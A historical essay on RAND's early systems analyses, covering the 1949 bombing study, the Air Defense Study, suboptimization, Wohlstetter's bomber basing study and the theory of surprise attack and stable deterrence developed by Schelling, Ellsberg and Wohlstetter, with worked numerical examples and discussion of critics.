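Most senior Air Force officers were pilots, and both historians quote the journalist Fred Kaplan's verdict that they "hated the study". This was partly professional interest, since they wanted an aircraft that flew higher and faster than any before it and had already chosen one. A fixed budget also made little sense to officers who were trying to expand a young service. The Air University, the service's college, dismissed RAND's designs as "budget" airplanes and wanted high speed "at whatever cost". No planner can follow that advice, because spending more on speed leaves less for everything else.

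General Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command and would have had to carry out the attack, reacted with what Collbohm called "intuitive disbelief". But he had shown some openness to the argument in November 1949, when he told RAND that the Air Force might do better with a great many slow aircraft carrying radar-jamming equipment.

LeMay also questioned the engine costs that favoured turboprops. The Air Force command that had supplied the figures then said they were wrong and the real difference was much smaller. Collbohm and Paxson suspected the command of changing the numbers to protect the B-52, and RAND kept its conclusion. They may have been right about the motive, but they still needed to know whether the turboprop won on both sets of figures. A search through 400,000 combinations is likely to favour designs whose costs the analysts have underestimated, so the winning design's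 costs need the closest checking.

Several other objections were sound whatever the officers' motives. Paxson had assumed that jets would be too expensive or too heavy for long-range bombing, but atomic bombs were getting smaller and jet engines were improving quickly. The Air Force had switched the B-52 design from turboprops to jets in October 1948. RAND knew about the hydrogen bomb programme but left it out of the study. The plan also required the Air Force to rethink where it based its bombers, a question the study did not examine. The Air University was right, too, that crews are not expendable in the way machines are.

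RAND tried to repair the study by adding more waves of attack, but this made the analysis too complex to give a definite answer. In its follow-up report of September 1950, RAND offered three options instead of one: the turboprop without refuelling, a six-engine jet that refuelled once, and the same jet refuelling twice. The Air Force chose the six-engine jet.

The study's method was better received than its recommendation. Edward Quade, Paxson's deputy, recalled that the Air Force "didn't like the answer but they liked the study". An Air Force staff paper accepted the conclusion as valid within the study's assumptions but blamed it on inadequate assumptions, which the Air Force had supplied. A company that can choose the criterion for a systems analysis has a good chance of getting the answer it wants, and according to Quade, aircraft companies were soon using these analyses to sell their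 own weapons.

### The Air Defense Study

RAND's researchers used the term "specification problem" when they reviewed what had gone wrong. Part of that problem was whether anyone could be sure of finding an optimum for something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. Hitch later quantified the uncertainty. If a plan rests on ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent.

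The next attempt began in July 1950 under E. J. Barlow and concerned the defence of the United States against Soviet bombers between 1953 and 1960. RAND's *Air Defense Study* (1951) ranked weapons by how cheaply they could provide a given level of protection to American targets in a full-scale atomic attack.

The report describes how the study kept growing. To recommend how far an interceptor, a fighter that attacks bombers, should be able to fly, an analyst has to know what extra range costs and where the targets are. Extra range is useful only if radar can detect the bombers far enough away, so the analyst also has to work out the cost of more radar. Different armaments or guided missiles near the cities might also change the answer. The team concluded that it had to model all of air defence at once. In the model, interceptors were about equally effective with any combat radius from 150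 to 350 miles, so the choice of range hardly mattered. RAND admitted that it had put a lot of work into questions that turned out to be unimportant.

Barlow's team had learned from the bombing study. It decided that the country would still need a defence after the first campaign, so it costed every weapon as if the Air Force had to replace its losses. Interceptors that survived could fight again, but missiles could not, so each missile needed a second one in reserve. This choice was reasonable, but it doubled the number of missiles to buy, and another reasonable choice would have made missiles look much better. The team also considered counting trained men instead of dollars but lacked the information to do so for every weapon.

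RAND was unusually frank about the report's reliability. Nobody had combat data for weapons that did not yet exist, and little was known about Soviet bombs and aircraft. When comparing dissimilar weapons, such as guns and interceptors, RAND advised ignoring any advantage smaller than a factor of three to five. For different designs of the same weapon, it trusted much smaller differences, because many of the errors would affect both designs alike.

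Hounshell counts the study as a second failure because it did not produce a workable general method for planning air warfare. RAND's managers decided to stop doing broad systems analyses of air defence and to concentrate on "key component problems in which large payoffs may exist". RAND had much more success with narrower questions, above all in a study of where to base bombers.

### The case for suboptimization

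Hitch (1953) argued for working on a smaller scale in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*. He complained that researchers usually "solved" the problem of choosing a criterion by adopting the first plausible one that came to mind, which is just as tempting when choosing a reward for training an AI model. He recommended care with suboptimization, which means solving part of a problem by a criterion chosen to serve the goals of the whole.

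The choice of armament for interceptors shows how well this can work. According to Hitch, the Air Force was content with weapons that gave an interceptor a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber, which was far better than anything in the Second World War. A RAND defence study found that buying interceptors and getting them into position cost so much that even lavish armament would add little to the total. More armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half but reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 per cent. Almost any plan for air defence would benefit from the change, so the analysts did not need to know how the war would start or what it was for.

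Partial criteria can also do harm. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) tells a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judges a chase by how fast the gap to the car is closing. When the driver suddenly accelerates away, the policeman thinks his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong. McKean also warns that a sales department trying to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense, or a production department trying to minimise unit cost, could reduce the whole firm's profits.

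The same thing can happen with the invented bombers above. An office that only buys aircraft pays $8 million per target destroyed with the cheap bomber and $10 million with the advanced one, so it picks the cheap one, while another office has to replace the crews. If a new crew costs *c* million dollars, the full cost per target in millions is 8 + *c* for the cheap bomber and 10 + *c*/4 for the advanced one. The advanced bomber is the better buy when *c* is more than about 2.7, but the purchasing office has no reason to consider the cost of crews.

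One of McKean's remedies was to charge each office for what it uses. The Navy was already selling clothing to military units instead of giving it away, which encouraged them to take care of it. McKean doubted that this would work for rifles and hand grenades, since a unit that had to buy them from its clothing allowance might make choices that suited its budget better than the country's defence. A price for crews could cover their training, but somebody would still have to decide what a life was worth, and the Air Defense Study had listed that among the things it could not quantify.

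Suboptimization also fails to explain what Paxson should have done differently, because the bombing study was already a suboptimization. It covered one strike in a war and one of the Air Force's missions, and it ranked fleets by a criterion that seemed to serve the whole. Making a problem smaller reduces the errors in the data, as the Air Defense Study found when it compared similar weapons, but it does not tell the analyst which criterion to use. To choose one, the analyst has to understand the larger problem well enough to know what solving the smaller one is meant to achieve.

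Hitch came to accept much of this. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, wrote that analysts may often be unable to help with low-level questions unless they also work on the higher-level objectives. Some of his colleagues were more worried, including Armen Alchian, who had played the hundred rounds against Williams. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that under the conditions of the time, systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft.

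Even deciding which problems to separate took judgement. Hitch thought that once the Air Force had decided to keep some bombers at home, analysts could safely treat the choice between larger bombers and refuelling in the air as a separate problem. They could not separate the choice between home and overseas bases, because it affected alliances and much else. After eight years of work on criteria, he said, RAND had found several to avoid but few that were generally useful. Yet its most successful systems analysis, finished the year before, was about the choice of bases.

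## The bomber basing study of 1951 to 1954

In the summer of 1951, the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planning staff, asked RAND how well American bombers could fight under atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, led the team that answered. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) worked out where the bombers of 1956 to 1961 should operate from.

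The Air Force already had a plan, devised when the Soviet Union had very few atomic bombs. By 1956 most of its strategic bombers would be B-47s, about 1,600 of them including a reconnaissance version. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles (about 3,240 kilometres) away and return without refuelling. In peacetime, about three-quarters of these aircraft would be at some 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles (about 6,100 kilometres) from the main industrial targets in the Soviet Union. When war broke out, nearly all of them would move to bases overseas and fight from there.

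### Four systems and four distances

The team compared four ways of using the same bomber. All four kept most of the aircraft in the United States in peacetime and made some use of tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight.

| System | Where the bombers operate in wartime | How they reach their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas | Bases close to the Soviet Union | Short flights |
| Intermediate overseas | Overseas bases further back | Longer flights with more refuelling |
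| Air-refuelled | The United States | Tankers refuel them on the way |
| Ground-refuelled | The United States | They land briefly at overseas bases to refuel |

The team judged each system by four distances. The distance from base to target determines how much refuelling a bomber needs, and the distance to a good entry point in the enemy's defences affects how many bombers enemy fighters shoot down. The distance from the base to its source of supply adds to running costs. The distance from the base to enemy airfields affects how many bombers the enemy can destroy on the ground. Improving one distance can worsen another, since a base close to Soviet targets is also close to Soviet bombers.

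### The cost of range

Extending a B-47's range with tankers was expensive, and each additional mile cost more than the last. The last column of this table follows from the other two.

| Combat radius in nautical miles | Cost as a multiple of the unrefuelled cost | Extra cost per 100 miles since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 1 | |
| 3,600 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 4,200 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5,200 | 10 | 0.50 |

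The cost rises because each additional tanker adds less range than the one before, and planners need a margin in case a mid-air rendezvous goes wrong. A bigger bomber could have flown without refuelling, but it would have cost far more and been easier for fighters to intercept.

Refuelling on the ground was much cheaper than refuelling in the air. Building, equipping and running an overseas refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s based in the United States. The team then costed a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The air-refuelled campaign cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one, although both used the same bombers and American bases. The air-refuelled system spent about six times as much on extending range. Keeping its tanker bill even that low meant sending fewer bombers at a time and losing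 more of them to Soviet fighters.

Changing the criterion made little difference to this result. RAND's working paper *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* put the cost of a sortie, one flight by one bomber, at $2.3 million with ground refuelling and $8.6 million with tankers. The costs per bomber were $17.2 million and $63.2 million. The ratio is about 3.7 either way, because both versions of the force could fly about six sorties a month. In Paxson's bombing study, by contrast, a badly chosen criterion could distort the result.

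If distance to the target were all that mattered, the advanced overseas system would rank first, the intermediate overseas system second, and the two systems based in the United States last.

### Routes and supplies

The shortest routes from the United States reach the Soviet Union from the north. If every bomber came that way, the Soviet Union could gather its fighters there. Bases around the edge of the Soviet Union allow attacks from several sides, forcing the defenders to spread out. Bombers coming from the south could also fly more of the way in darkness, when the team expected Soviet fighters to be fewer and less effective. When the team let the Soviet side rearrange its fighters against each American system, every system lost more bombers, and the air-refuelled system's losses were especially heavy.

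An air-refuelled bomber could take a longer route to spend less time over Soviet territory. This required more tankers per bomber, but fewer bombers would be shot down, so the Air Force could do the job with a smaller force and fewer tankers in total.

Operating a wing from overseas added more than 50 per cent to its peacetime cost, mostly because it needed extra bases, support and air transport. The base's distance from the source of supply made little difference, even at 10,000 miles by sea. Climate could matter more, since construction in the Arctic could cost five times as much as elsewhere.

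### The enemy's reply

The team then estimated the damage from a Soviet attack on the bases. A surprise strike using 120 bombs against the bases in the United States could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away, and losses would fall below 20 per cent. But 18 of the 30 American bases were near a coast or the Canadian border, where crews would have less than two hours' warning and in some cases less than one.

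The overseas bases were more vulnerable. A third of the planned operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Crews would seldom have time to escape. A single 40-kiloton bomb, nearly three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases. A small number of bombs could therefore eliminate most of the aircraft that had survived at home and moved overseas.

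The team tried to improve the overseas bases before rejecting them. Extra radar, interceptors, shelters and other defences raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 per cent. These figures imply that the defences doubled the share of bombers surviving. But the gain depended on how hard the Soviet Union attacked, and it could respond to additional bases by using more bombs and to stronger shelters by using bigger ones.

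Moving the bases part of the way back did not help much. Distance reduces the number of sorties an enemy can fly, which helps against conventional bombs because they do their damage gradually, but one atomic bomb is enough to wreck a base full of parked aircraft. The intermediate bases were also outside the deep radar network that protected the American interior, so their crews could not rely on getting away in time.

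Refuelling bases avoided the problem because they were usually empty. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory. The Air Force could prepare more of these bases than it needed, vary which ones it used, and put dummy bombers on some of the others, so an attacker would probably waste bombs on empty runways.

The final comparison counted all four distances. The ground-refuelled system had tied for last when only distance to target was counted, but it now came first because it destroyed the chosen targets at the lowest cost. If the Soviet Union committed only 30 bombs and 200 bombers to attacking the American force, the advanced overseas system ranked between the two systems based in the United States. At 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the advanced overseas system cost as much as the air-refuelled system. The intermediate overseas system came last because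 extending its range was expensive and it was still vulnerable.

### Why the Air Force could use the result

The Air Force was already negotiating for overseas sites and building on them, so it had to decide how to use them with or without RAND's advice. The team's recommendation used the planned sites, roughly the planned number of bombers and somewhat fewer tankers. The air-refuelled system might have needed as many as 1,700 large tankers, when the Air Force was planning to have 720 smaller ones. Unlike Paxson, who had told the Air Force to give up an aircraft it wanted, Wohlstetter's team accepted the B-47 and recommended changing where it would land.

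Using one bomber throughout also made the comparison more reliable, because any error in estimating the total strength of Soviet air defences would affect every system. The Air Defense Study had relied on comparisons between similar weapons for the same reason. Many of the remaining simplifications favoured the losing systems. For instance, the team ignored possible bomber losses from trouble with multiple refuellings, which made the air-refuelled system look better. It counted the bombers destroyed at overseas bases but left out some of the indirect effects of an attack, which made the overseas systems look better. Even when the team assumed that a bomber overseas could fly twice as many sorties as one in the United States, the ground-refuelled system destroyed targets faster for the same money.

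The study also used a better criterion than Paxson's. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) explained that the team had used narrower measures along the way, such as the number of bombers surviving an attack. Maximizing that number alone would favour taking the bombers apart and burying them under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would survive but could not be used. The team therefore ranked whole systems by the cost of destroying a given set of targets while the enemy defended itself and attacked the bases. This was suboptimization done with some care, because the team based its criterion for the bases on the purpose of the bombers.

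The team also took the enemy's choices into account without solving a game for its equilibrium. Wohlstetter describes RAND analysts working through map exercises, in which they tried a tactic, looked for the enemy's best counter, then did the same with another tactic. He called this matching "one kind of minimax analysis", but thought it could be more informative than a formal game, because players in a game put their ingenuity into exploiting the rules, when the real doubt is often about what the rules should be.

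This shortcut suited the problem because air bases take years to build and are hard to hide, so the Soviet Union could choose its reply after seeing them. A planner could compare base networks by how each fared against the best Soviet reply, without calculating the probabilities for a mixed strategy. But a predictable pattern in the daily choice of refuelling bases would invite an attack, so the team recommended randomness and feints for that choice, though it hardly needed the full mathematics of mixed strategies to see why.

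Good design could also make parts of the analysis unnecessary. A bombed runway was still usable if a long enough stretch was intact and an aircraft could reach it by undamaged taxiways. Simulating all the possible paths would have been slow and expensive on the computers of the time. Extra taxiways were cheap, and with enough of them an aircraft could almost always reach an intact stretch, so nobody needed to calculate the paths. A wide margin for error like this also reduces the harm from relying on an uncertain model.

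The report stated the limits of its conclusion. Most of the campaigns used only one set of targets, Soviet industry. Bases close to the front had an advantage against an advancing army, because the targets changed quickly and bombers had to keep up.

### What the Air Force changed

RAND worked hard to persuade people. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked the team to speed up its work. The team finished the first phase in 1953 and, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), briefed it extensively throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. An Air Staff committee reviewed the work that September. The full report came out in April 1954, after most of the arguing was over.

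By then the Air Force planned to keep some of its medium bomber wings in the United States and refuel them at overseas bases, much as the team had recommended. It had previously intended to send all of them to fight from overseas. But Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force had been modifying its plans because the Soviet stockpile was growing. The Air Force had always intended to operate its heavy bombers from home, and it already had an evacuation plan. The study probably pushed the Air Force further and faster in a direction it had begun to take, though nobody can say exactly how much of the change was due to RAND.

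Some of the advice was about procedure. The team wanted crews to evacuate automatically when the number of unidentified aircraft on radar passed a statistical threshold. It suggested setting the threshold low enough to cause two or three false alarms a year, which would double as practice. It also wanted to separate evacuation from deployment for attack, so that crews would save the aircraft before spending time loading equipment for a month overseas.

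In its 1956 report, RAND said that the warning network still had large holes and that the bomber force responded too slowly. It recommended about fifty further measures, which would cost roughly 5 per cent of the planned spending on the bombers and their defence. While the Air Force was absorbing the original recommendations, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) had already concluded that they would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles arriving with almost no warning.

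Readers sometimes thought Wohlstetter opposed all overseas bases, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror", his later article on deterrence, reinforced that impression. When an Air Force general read the article that way, Wohlstetter (1960) replied in *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that such bases were "indispensable". Most American bombers still could not attack the Soviet Union without using them at some point. For a limited war fought with conventional bombs, they were also far cheaper than intercontinental flights.

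Hounshell considers the basing study perhaps the most famous of RAND's systems studies, and the one with the greatest effect on Air Force policy before 1962. But Hounshell warns that its fame has distorted the history of RAND, because writers have treated the methods and style of one small team as those of the whole organisation. The warning also applies to anyone looking for lessons about formal analysis. RAND had produced the bombing study and the Air Defense Study only a few years earlier, with many of the same tools.

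### Planning for what an enemy could do

One could object that the study was based on what the Soviet Union could do rather than on what it had or intended. The calculations used a projected Soviet force for 1956 and assumed that this force might carry out a well-planned surprise attack. The report acknowledged that nobody reliably knew what the Soviet Union would be capable of by then.

Evidence about Soviet bombers partly supports the objection. The team expected the main Soviet long-range bomber in 1956 to be the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29. A Tu-4 could not attack any base in the United States and return without refuelling, so an attack on the scale the team considered would have required Soviet crews to master refuelling in the air or fly one-way missions. By 1956 the Soviet Union had begun producing better long-range bombers, but it built far fewer than American intelligence predicted,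 and the "bomber gap" that alarmed Congress in the mid-1950s never appeared.

This evidence weakens the study's sense of urgency more than its ranking of the basing systems. The ground-refuelled system came first even when the team assumed an attack with only 30 bombs. Adding overseas refuelling bases was also much cheaper than adding overseas operating bases, even before counting any damage from an attack. The team conceded that overseas operating bases would look better if the Americans became confident that the Soviet force was much smaller than expected, but in 1954 they had no good way of finding out.

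RAND replied that prudence required planning for capabilities. Its analysts said they had generally assumed smaller Soviet capabilities than the intelligence estimates did, and that those estimates had been too low in the past. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because estimates that were once too low can later be too high, as happened with the bombers. RAND had a better argument about intentions. In November 1941, American Army staff officers who knew a good deal about Japan's plans thought an attack improbable because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether an attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success. Most of them thought the chance was closer to 40 per cent, and Japan attacked anyway.

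The low cost of protection also strengthens RAND's case. For a rough calculation, suppose protection takes 5 per cent of a fixed budget, so the Air Force can have 100 unprotected bombers or 95 protected ones. Suppose also that a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of an unprotected force and 20 per cent of a protected one. If the chance of an attack is *q*, the expected number of surviving bombers is 100 − 80*q* without protection and 95 − 19*q* with it. Protection gives the larger number if *q* is above about 8 per cent.

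A planner who put the probability of an attack below 8 per cent might prefer the larger force because it gives a higher expected number of bombers. That is a poor criterion, because it values a bomber that is never needed as much as one that survives an attack. If the attack comes, the Air Force has 76 bombers with protection and 20 without. A planner who cares mainly about that case should buy protection even if an attack is much less likely than 8 per cent, but not at any price, and so still needs some view of what the enemy is likely to do.

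Wohlstetter knew that this kind of caution could be taken too far. An enemy with unlimited resources can defeat any plan, so he advised setting realistic limits on the enemy's resources and then assuming the enemy would use them in the most damaging way. He also advised preparing for an "inert" enemy, one that carries on as before after its opponent has changed strategy. Large bureaucracies often behave this way, and a force designed only for a brilliant opponent might be unable to take advantage of a slow one.

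Reasoning from capability is also much better at showing that a force needs protection than at showing how large it should be. In 1956, when many Americans wanted to match the Soviet Union bomber for bomber, RAND's analysts called such matching irrelevant to deterrence, since one bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. They declined to say how many B-52s the country should buy.

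## The theory of surprise attack and stable deterrence

The basing study examined how American bombers could survive a Soviet attack, but gave little explanation of why either government would start a war that both expected to be a disaster. Thomas Schelling, a Yale economist who had spent the previous summer at RAND, took up that question in early 1958 while on sabbatical in London. His paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The paper begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would happily leave. But either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other will shoot first out of the same fear.

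### When striking first pays

Suppose a government values peace at 0, a war that it starts at −30 and a war that its enemy starts at −100. Striking first is much better than being attacked because the government's bombs would destroy many of the enemy's weapons on the ground. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will attack. The expected utility of waiting is −100*q*, and that of striking first is −30. The two are equal at *q* = 0.3, so a government that thinks an attack is more likely than that maximizes its expected utility by striking first, even though it prefers peace.

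Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), he gave the general formula:

critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

The table applies it to four situations, with invented values.

| Situation | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Threshold |
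|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy's weapons are exposed | 0 | −30 | −100 | 0.30 |
| Enemy's weapons are protected | 0 | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| Enemy adds exposed missiles nearby | 0 | −32 | −160 | 0.20 |
| Enemy's weapons are exposed and peace has become worse | −25 | −30 | −100 | 0.07 |

A second-strike force raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. If the enemy keeps its weapons in submarines, a first strike leaves most of them intact, so starting the war is nearly as bad as being attacked first. American submarines therefore give the Soviet Union less reason to attack in a panic, and Soviet submarines do the same for the United States. If striking first were just as bad as being struck first, a loss of 100, even certainty that an attack was coming would be no reason to strike first.

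Exposed missiles have the opposite effect. Ellsberg considered a plan to put medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer in retaliation, but they would add a great deal to the damage from an American first strike. The Soviet threshold would therefore fall. The American threshold would fall too, because the United States would have more to gain by going first, and that would give Soviet leaders another reason to expect an attack. An analyst who looked only at retaliation might still approve the plan, since more missiles could hardly reduce the damage from it. The United States did put missiles of this kind in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

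Peace can also become less valuable to a government, as when it is losing a limited war or facing an uprising. It then has less to lose by striking first, and in the last row of the table a 7 per cent chance of being attacked is enough to make it strike.

A low threshold is dangerous because warning systems give false alarms. Suppose a radar network detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet nights. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 per cent. In a crisis, when the chance might be 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 50 per cent. A government would then attack if its threshold were 30 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent.

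### How fear can feed on fear

Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could build on each other until two calculating governments went to war. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through accident or madness. If the enemy's probability is *P*, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so attacking is better when *P* is above 0.5.

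To his disappointment, the fears did not build up. With a 20 per cent chance of a mistake on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4. Both sides wait, and because each knows the other will, neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack and get nothing. Either the original danger is enough to start a war by itself, or worrying about the other side's worries makes no difference.

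In the same game, suppose the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.1 to the first side and a surprise attack 0.2, so the first side prefers to attack. The enemy can work this out, so it attacks too, and both get 0. If the first side visibly lost its ability to achieve surprise, it would wait and get 0.1, and the enemy would also be better off. Schelling concluded that a country could sometimes gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, much as one business partner might buy the other a padlock for their shared safe.

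Schelling's second model produces a spiral of fear because each government chooses how sensitive to make its warning system, rather than whether to attack. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger retaliation against an enemy that has not attacked. The more a government fears an attack, the more sensitive it makes its system, which gives the other side more reason to be afraid.

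Suppose an accident raises one side's chance of attacking by mistake by one percentage point, and each side responds to every extra point of danger by adding half a point of its own. The other side's chance rises by 0.5, the first side's by another 0.25, the other's by another 0.125, and so on. The total rises level off at 1.33 points for the first side and 0.67 for the other. If the two sides respond to each point with *a* and *b* points, the first side's total rise is 1/(1 − *ab*) points. This is finite only if *ab* is less than 1, so if each side adds 1.2 points for every point, the danger keeps growing.

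Wilson (2019) recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that by October 1957 Strategic Air Command was already putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off after radar operators mistook meteorites and other objects for an attack. He said that if Soviet bombers took off in response, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun. When RAND analysts recommended a few false alarms a year as practice, they considered the benefit to American crews but overlooked how much the alarms might frighten the Soviets.

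### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence is "not automatic". A country deters an attack by being able to strike back after suffering one, and it can own many bombs without having that ability. Many politicians and scientists had believed that neither side would dare to attack once both had nuclear weapons.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater. He calculated that even then, the chance of a bomber surviving the attack was about one in a million.

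A retaliatory force had to do six things: operate for years in peacetime without ruinous costs or accidents, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. If each of the last five had a 70 per cent chance of success, only about a sixth of the weapons would destroy their targets. The enemy could also study the force and concentrate on its weakest point.

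No single remedy was enough. Bombers on alert needed warning, and Soviet missiles would soon give almost none. Spreading bombers among more bases helped for a while, but a new base cost far more than the one extra weapon needed to destroy it. The average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, though many people thought a third of the bombers were always in the air. Planners could not count on the next invention either, because contractors' promises were unreliable; the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Deterrence in the 1960s would take continuing effort and expense, because each protective measure would work only until the enemy found an answer to it.

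Wohlstetter was right about what deterrence requires but too pessimistic about how soon the United States might lose it. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and that the "missile gap", like the bomber gap before it, did not exist.

### Where "stability" came from

Wilson found that Schelling brought the idea of stability to nuclear deterrence from economics, though strategists and historians have usually treated it as part of the logic of deterrence itself. Schelling trained as a Keynesian macroeconomist in the 1940s, building models in which national income and total demand adjust to each other. An equilibrium in such a model is stable if the economy returns to it after a small disturbance. Schelling tested for this by drawing a curve for each variable and checking which crossed the other from below. In 1958 he applied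 the same test to two probabilities of accidental attack and kept the economists' word "multiplier".

Schelling's paper did not mention protecting weapons for a second strike, because he did not yet know RAND's work on this. Wohlstetter had been recommending protection for years without calling it stabilizing. Soon after Schelling's paper reached RAND, Wohlstetter began using the word. In a typescript from September 1958, he wrote that the balance was "unstable", crossed that out, and wrote instead that it was not automatic and that a "stable equilibrium" would take ingenuity. By December Schelling had adopted Wohlstetter's idea and was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

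Wilson concludes that stability was "the artifact of a model" and that its main purpose may have been to give strategists confidence. The history is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far. An idea borrowed from economics can still be correct, and in Ellsberg's formula protecting weapons raises the threshold without any assumptions from macroeconomics.

Wilson's evidence weakens Schelling's second model more. In that model, each side assumes that the other's probability of attacking will stay fixed, although it keeps changing. Schelling's teacher, William Fellner, had criticized the same assumption in models of two competing firms. Nobody measured how strongly the two air forces reacted to each other, so nobody knew whether *ab* was less than 1. Yet during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised the Kennedy administration that if it used nuclear weapons at all, it should use a few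 selectively, to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Wilson attributes this confidence to a Keynesian's belief that a stable system can absorb a shock.

### Whether rational players can deter each other

Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that a consistent game theorist would have recommended war, as John von Neumann did. Von Neumann saw the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and he favoured attacking immediately. Field points out that others in Washington took this position seriously, including Presidents Truman and Eisenhower, who both seriously considered a preventive war before deciding against it.

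Von Neumann's conclusion depends on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a successful surprise attack has to be better than peace. Schelling gave peace twice the value of a successful surprise, so a player who expects the enemy to wait should also wait. Schelling's ranking was more reasonable, because even a successful attack would have killed so many people and some Soviet bombers might have gotten through.

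Field has a better case on retaliation. He argues that deterrence works only if both sides adopt strategies that purely self-interested players could not defend as rational. A country that has lost its cities does not get them back by destroying the enemy's. If its leaders cared only about consequences for themselves, they might not retaliate, and an attacker who knew this would again expect a loss of 30 from striking first, however many submarines the victim had. The threshold of 0.9 therefore depends on the belief that people will carry out a threat when doing so no longer benefits them. Most people would expect them to, but that expectation comes from knowledge of human beings and cannot be derived from a theorem about self-interested players. Schelling partly accepted this. He wrote that the principles of successful play in games that mix conflict and cooperation could not be worked out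 by pure analysis, and he called for more experiments.

### The critics and the strategists' replies

In 1963 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called the strategists "new civilian militarists" who treated nuclear war as an intellectual game. Anatol Rapoport's criticism in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) went deeper. He argued that strategists were using the mathematics where its conditions did not hold. Nobody could estimate the probability of nuclear war from past frequencies, because two nuclear powers had never fought one. The utilities that strategists assigned to millions of deaths were arbitrary. They also took the enemy's hostility as given, so they did not ask how far their own preparations had caused it.

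The last charge is unfair to Schelling, whose paper was about how one side's precautions frighten the other. The first two are hard to answer if anyone means to use the threshold of 0.3 literally, because nobody knew whether −30 and −100 were right or how likely an attack was.

Schelling reviewed the book in 1964 and reduced it to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. He rejected both, calling the second "not a bad guess" but wrong. His defense of game theory was reasonable, since his own model of stability was not really a game. He later said that no theoretical contribution to security studies had depended on game theory at all. But this reply does not answer Rapoport's complaint about the numbers, which applies to any expected-utility calculation.

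Ellsberg had a better answer. He complained that officials rejected abstract frameworks as too simple and then made decisions using cruder models they had never written down. He described his framework as "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers. The European missiles are a case that supports him. An official could see that exposed missiles would lower the threshold without knowing its value, but would probably have missed this effect by looking only at how much damage the missiles could do.

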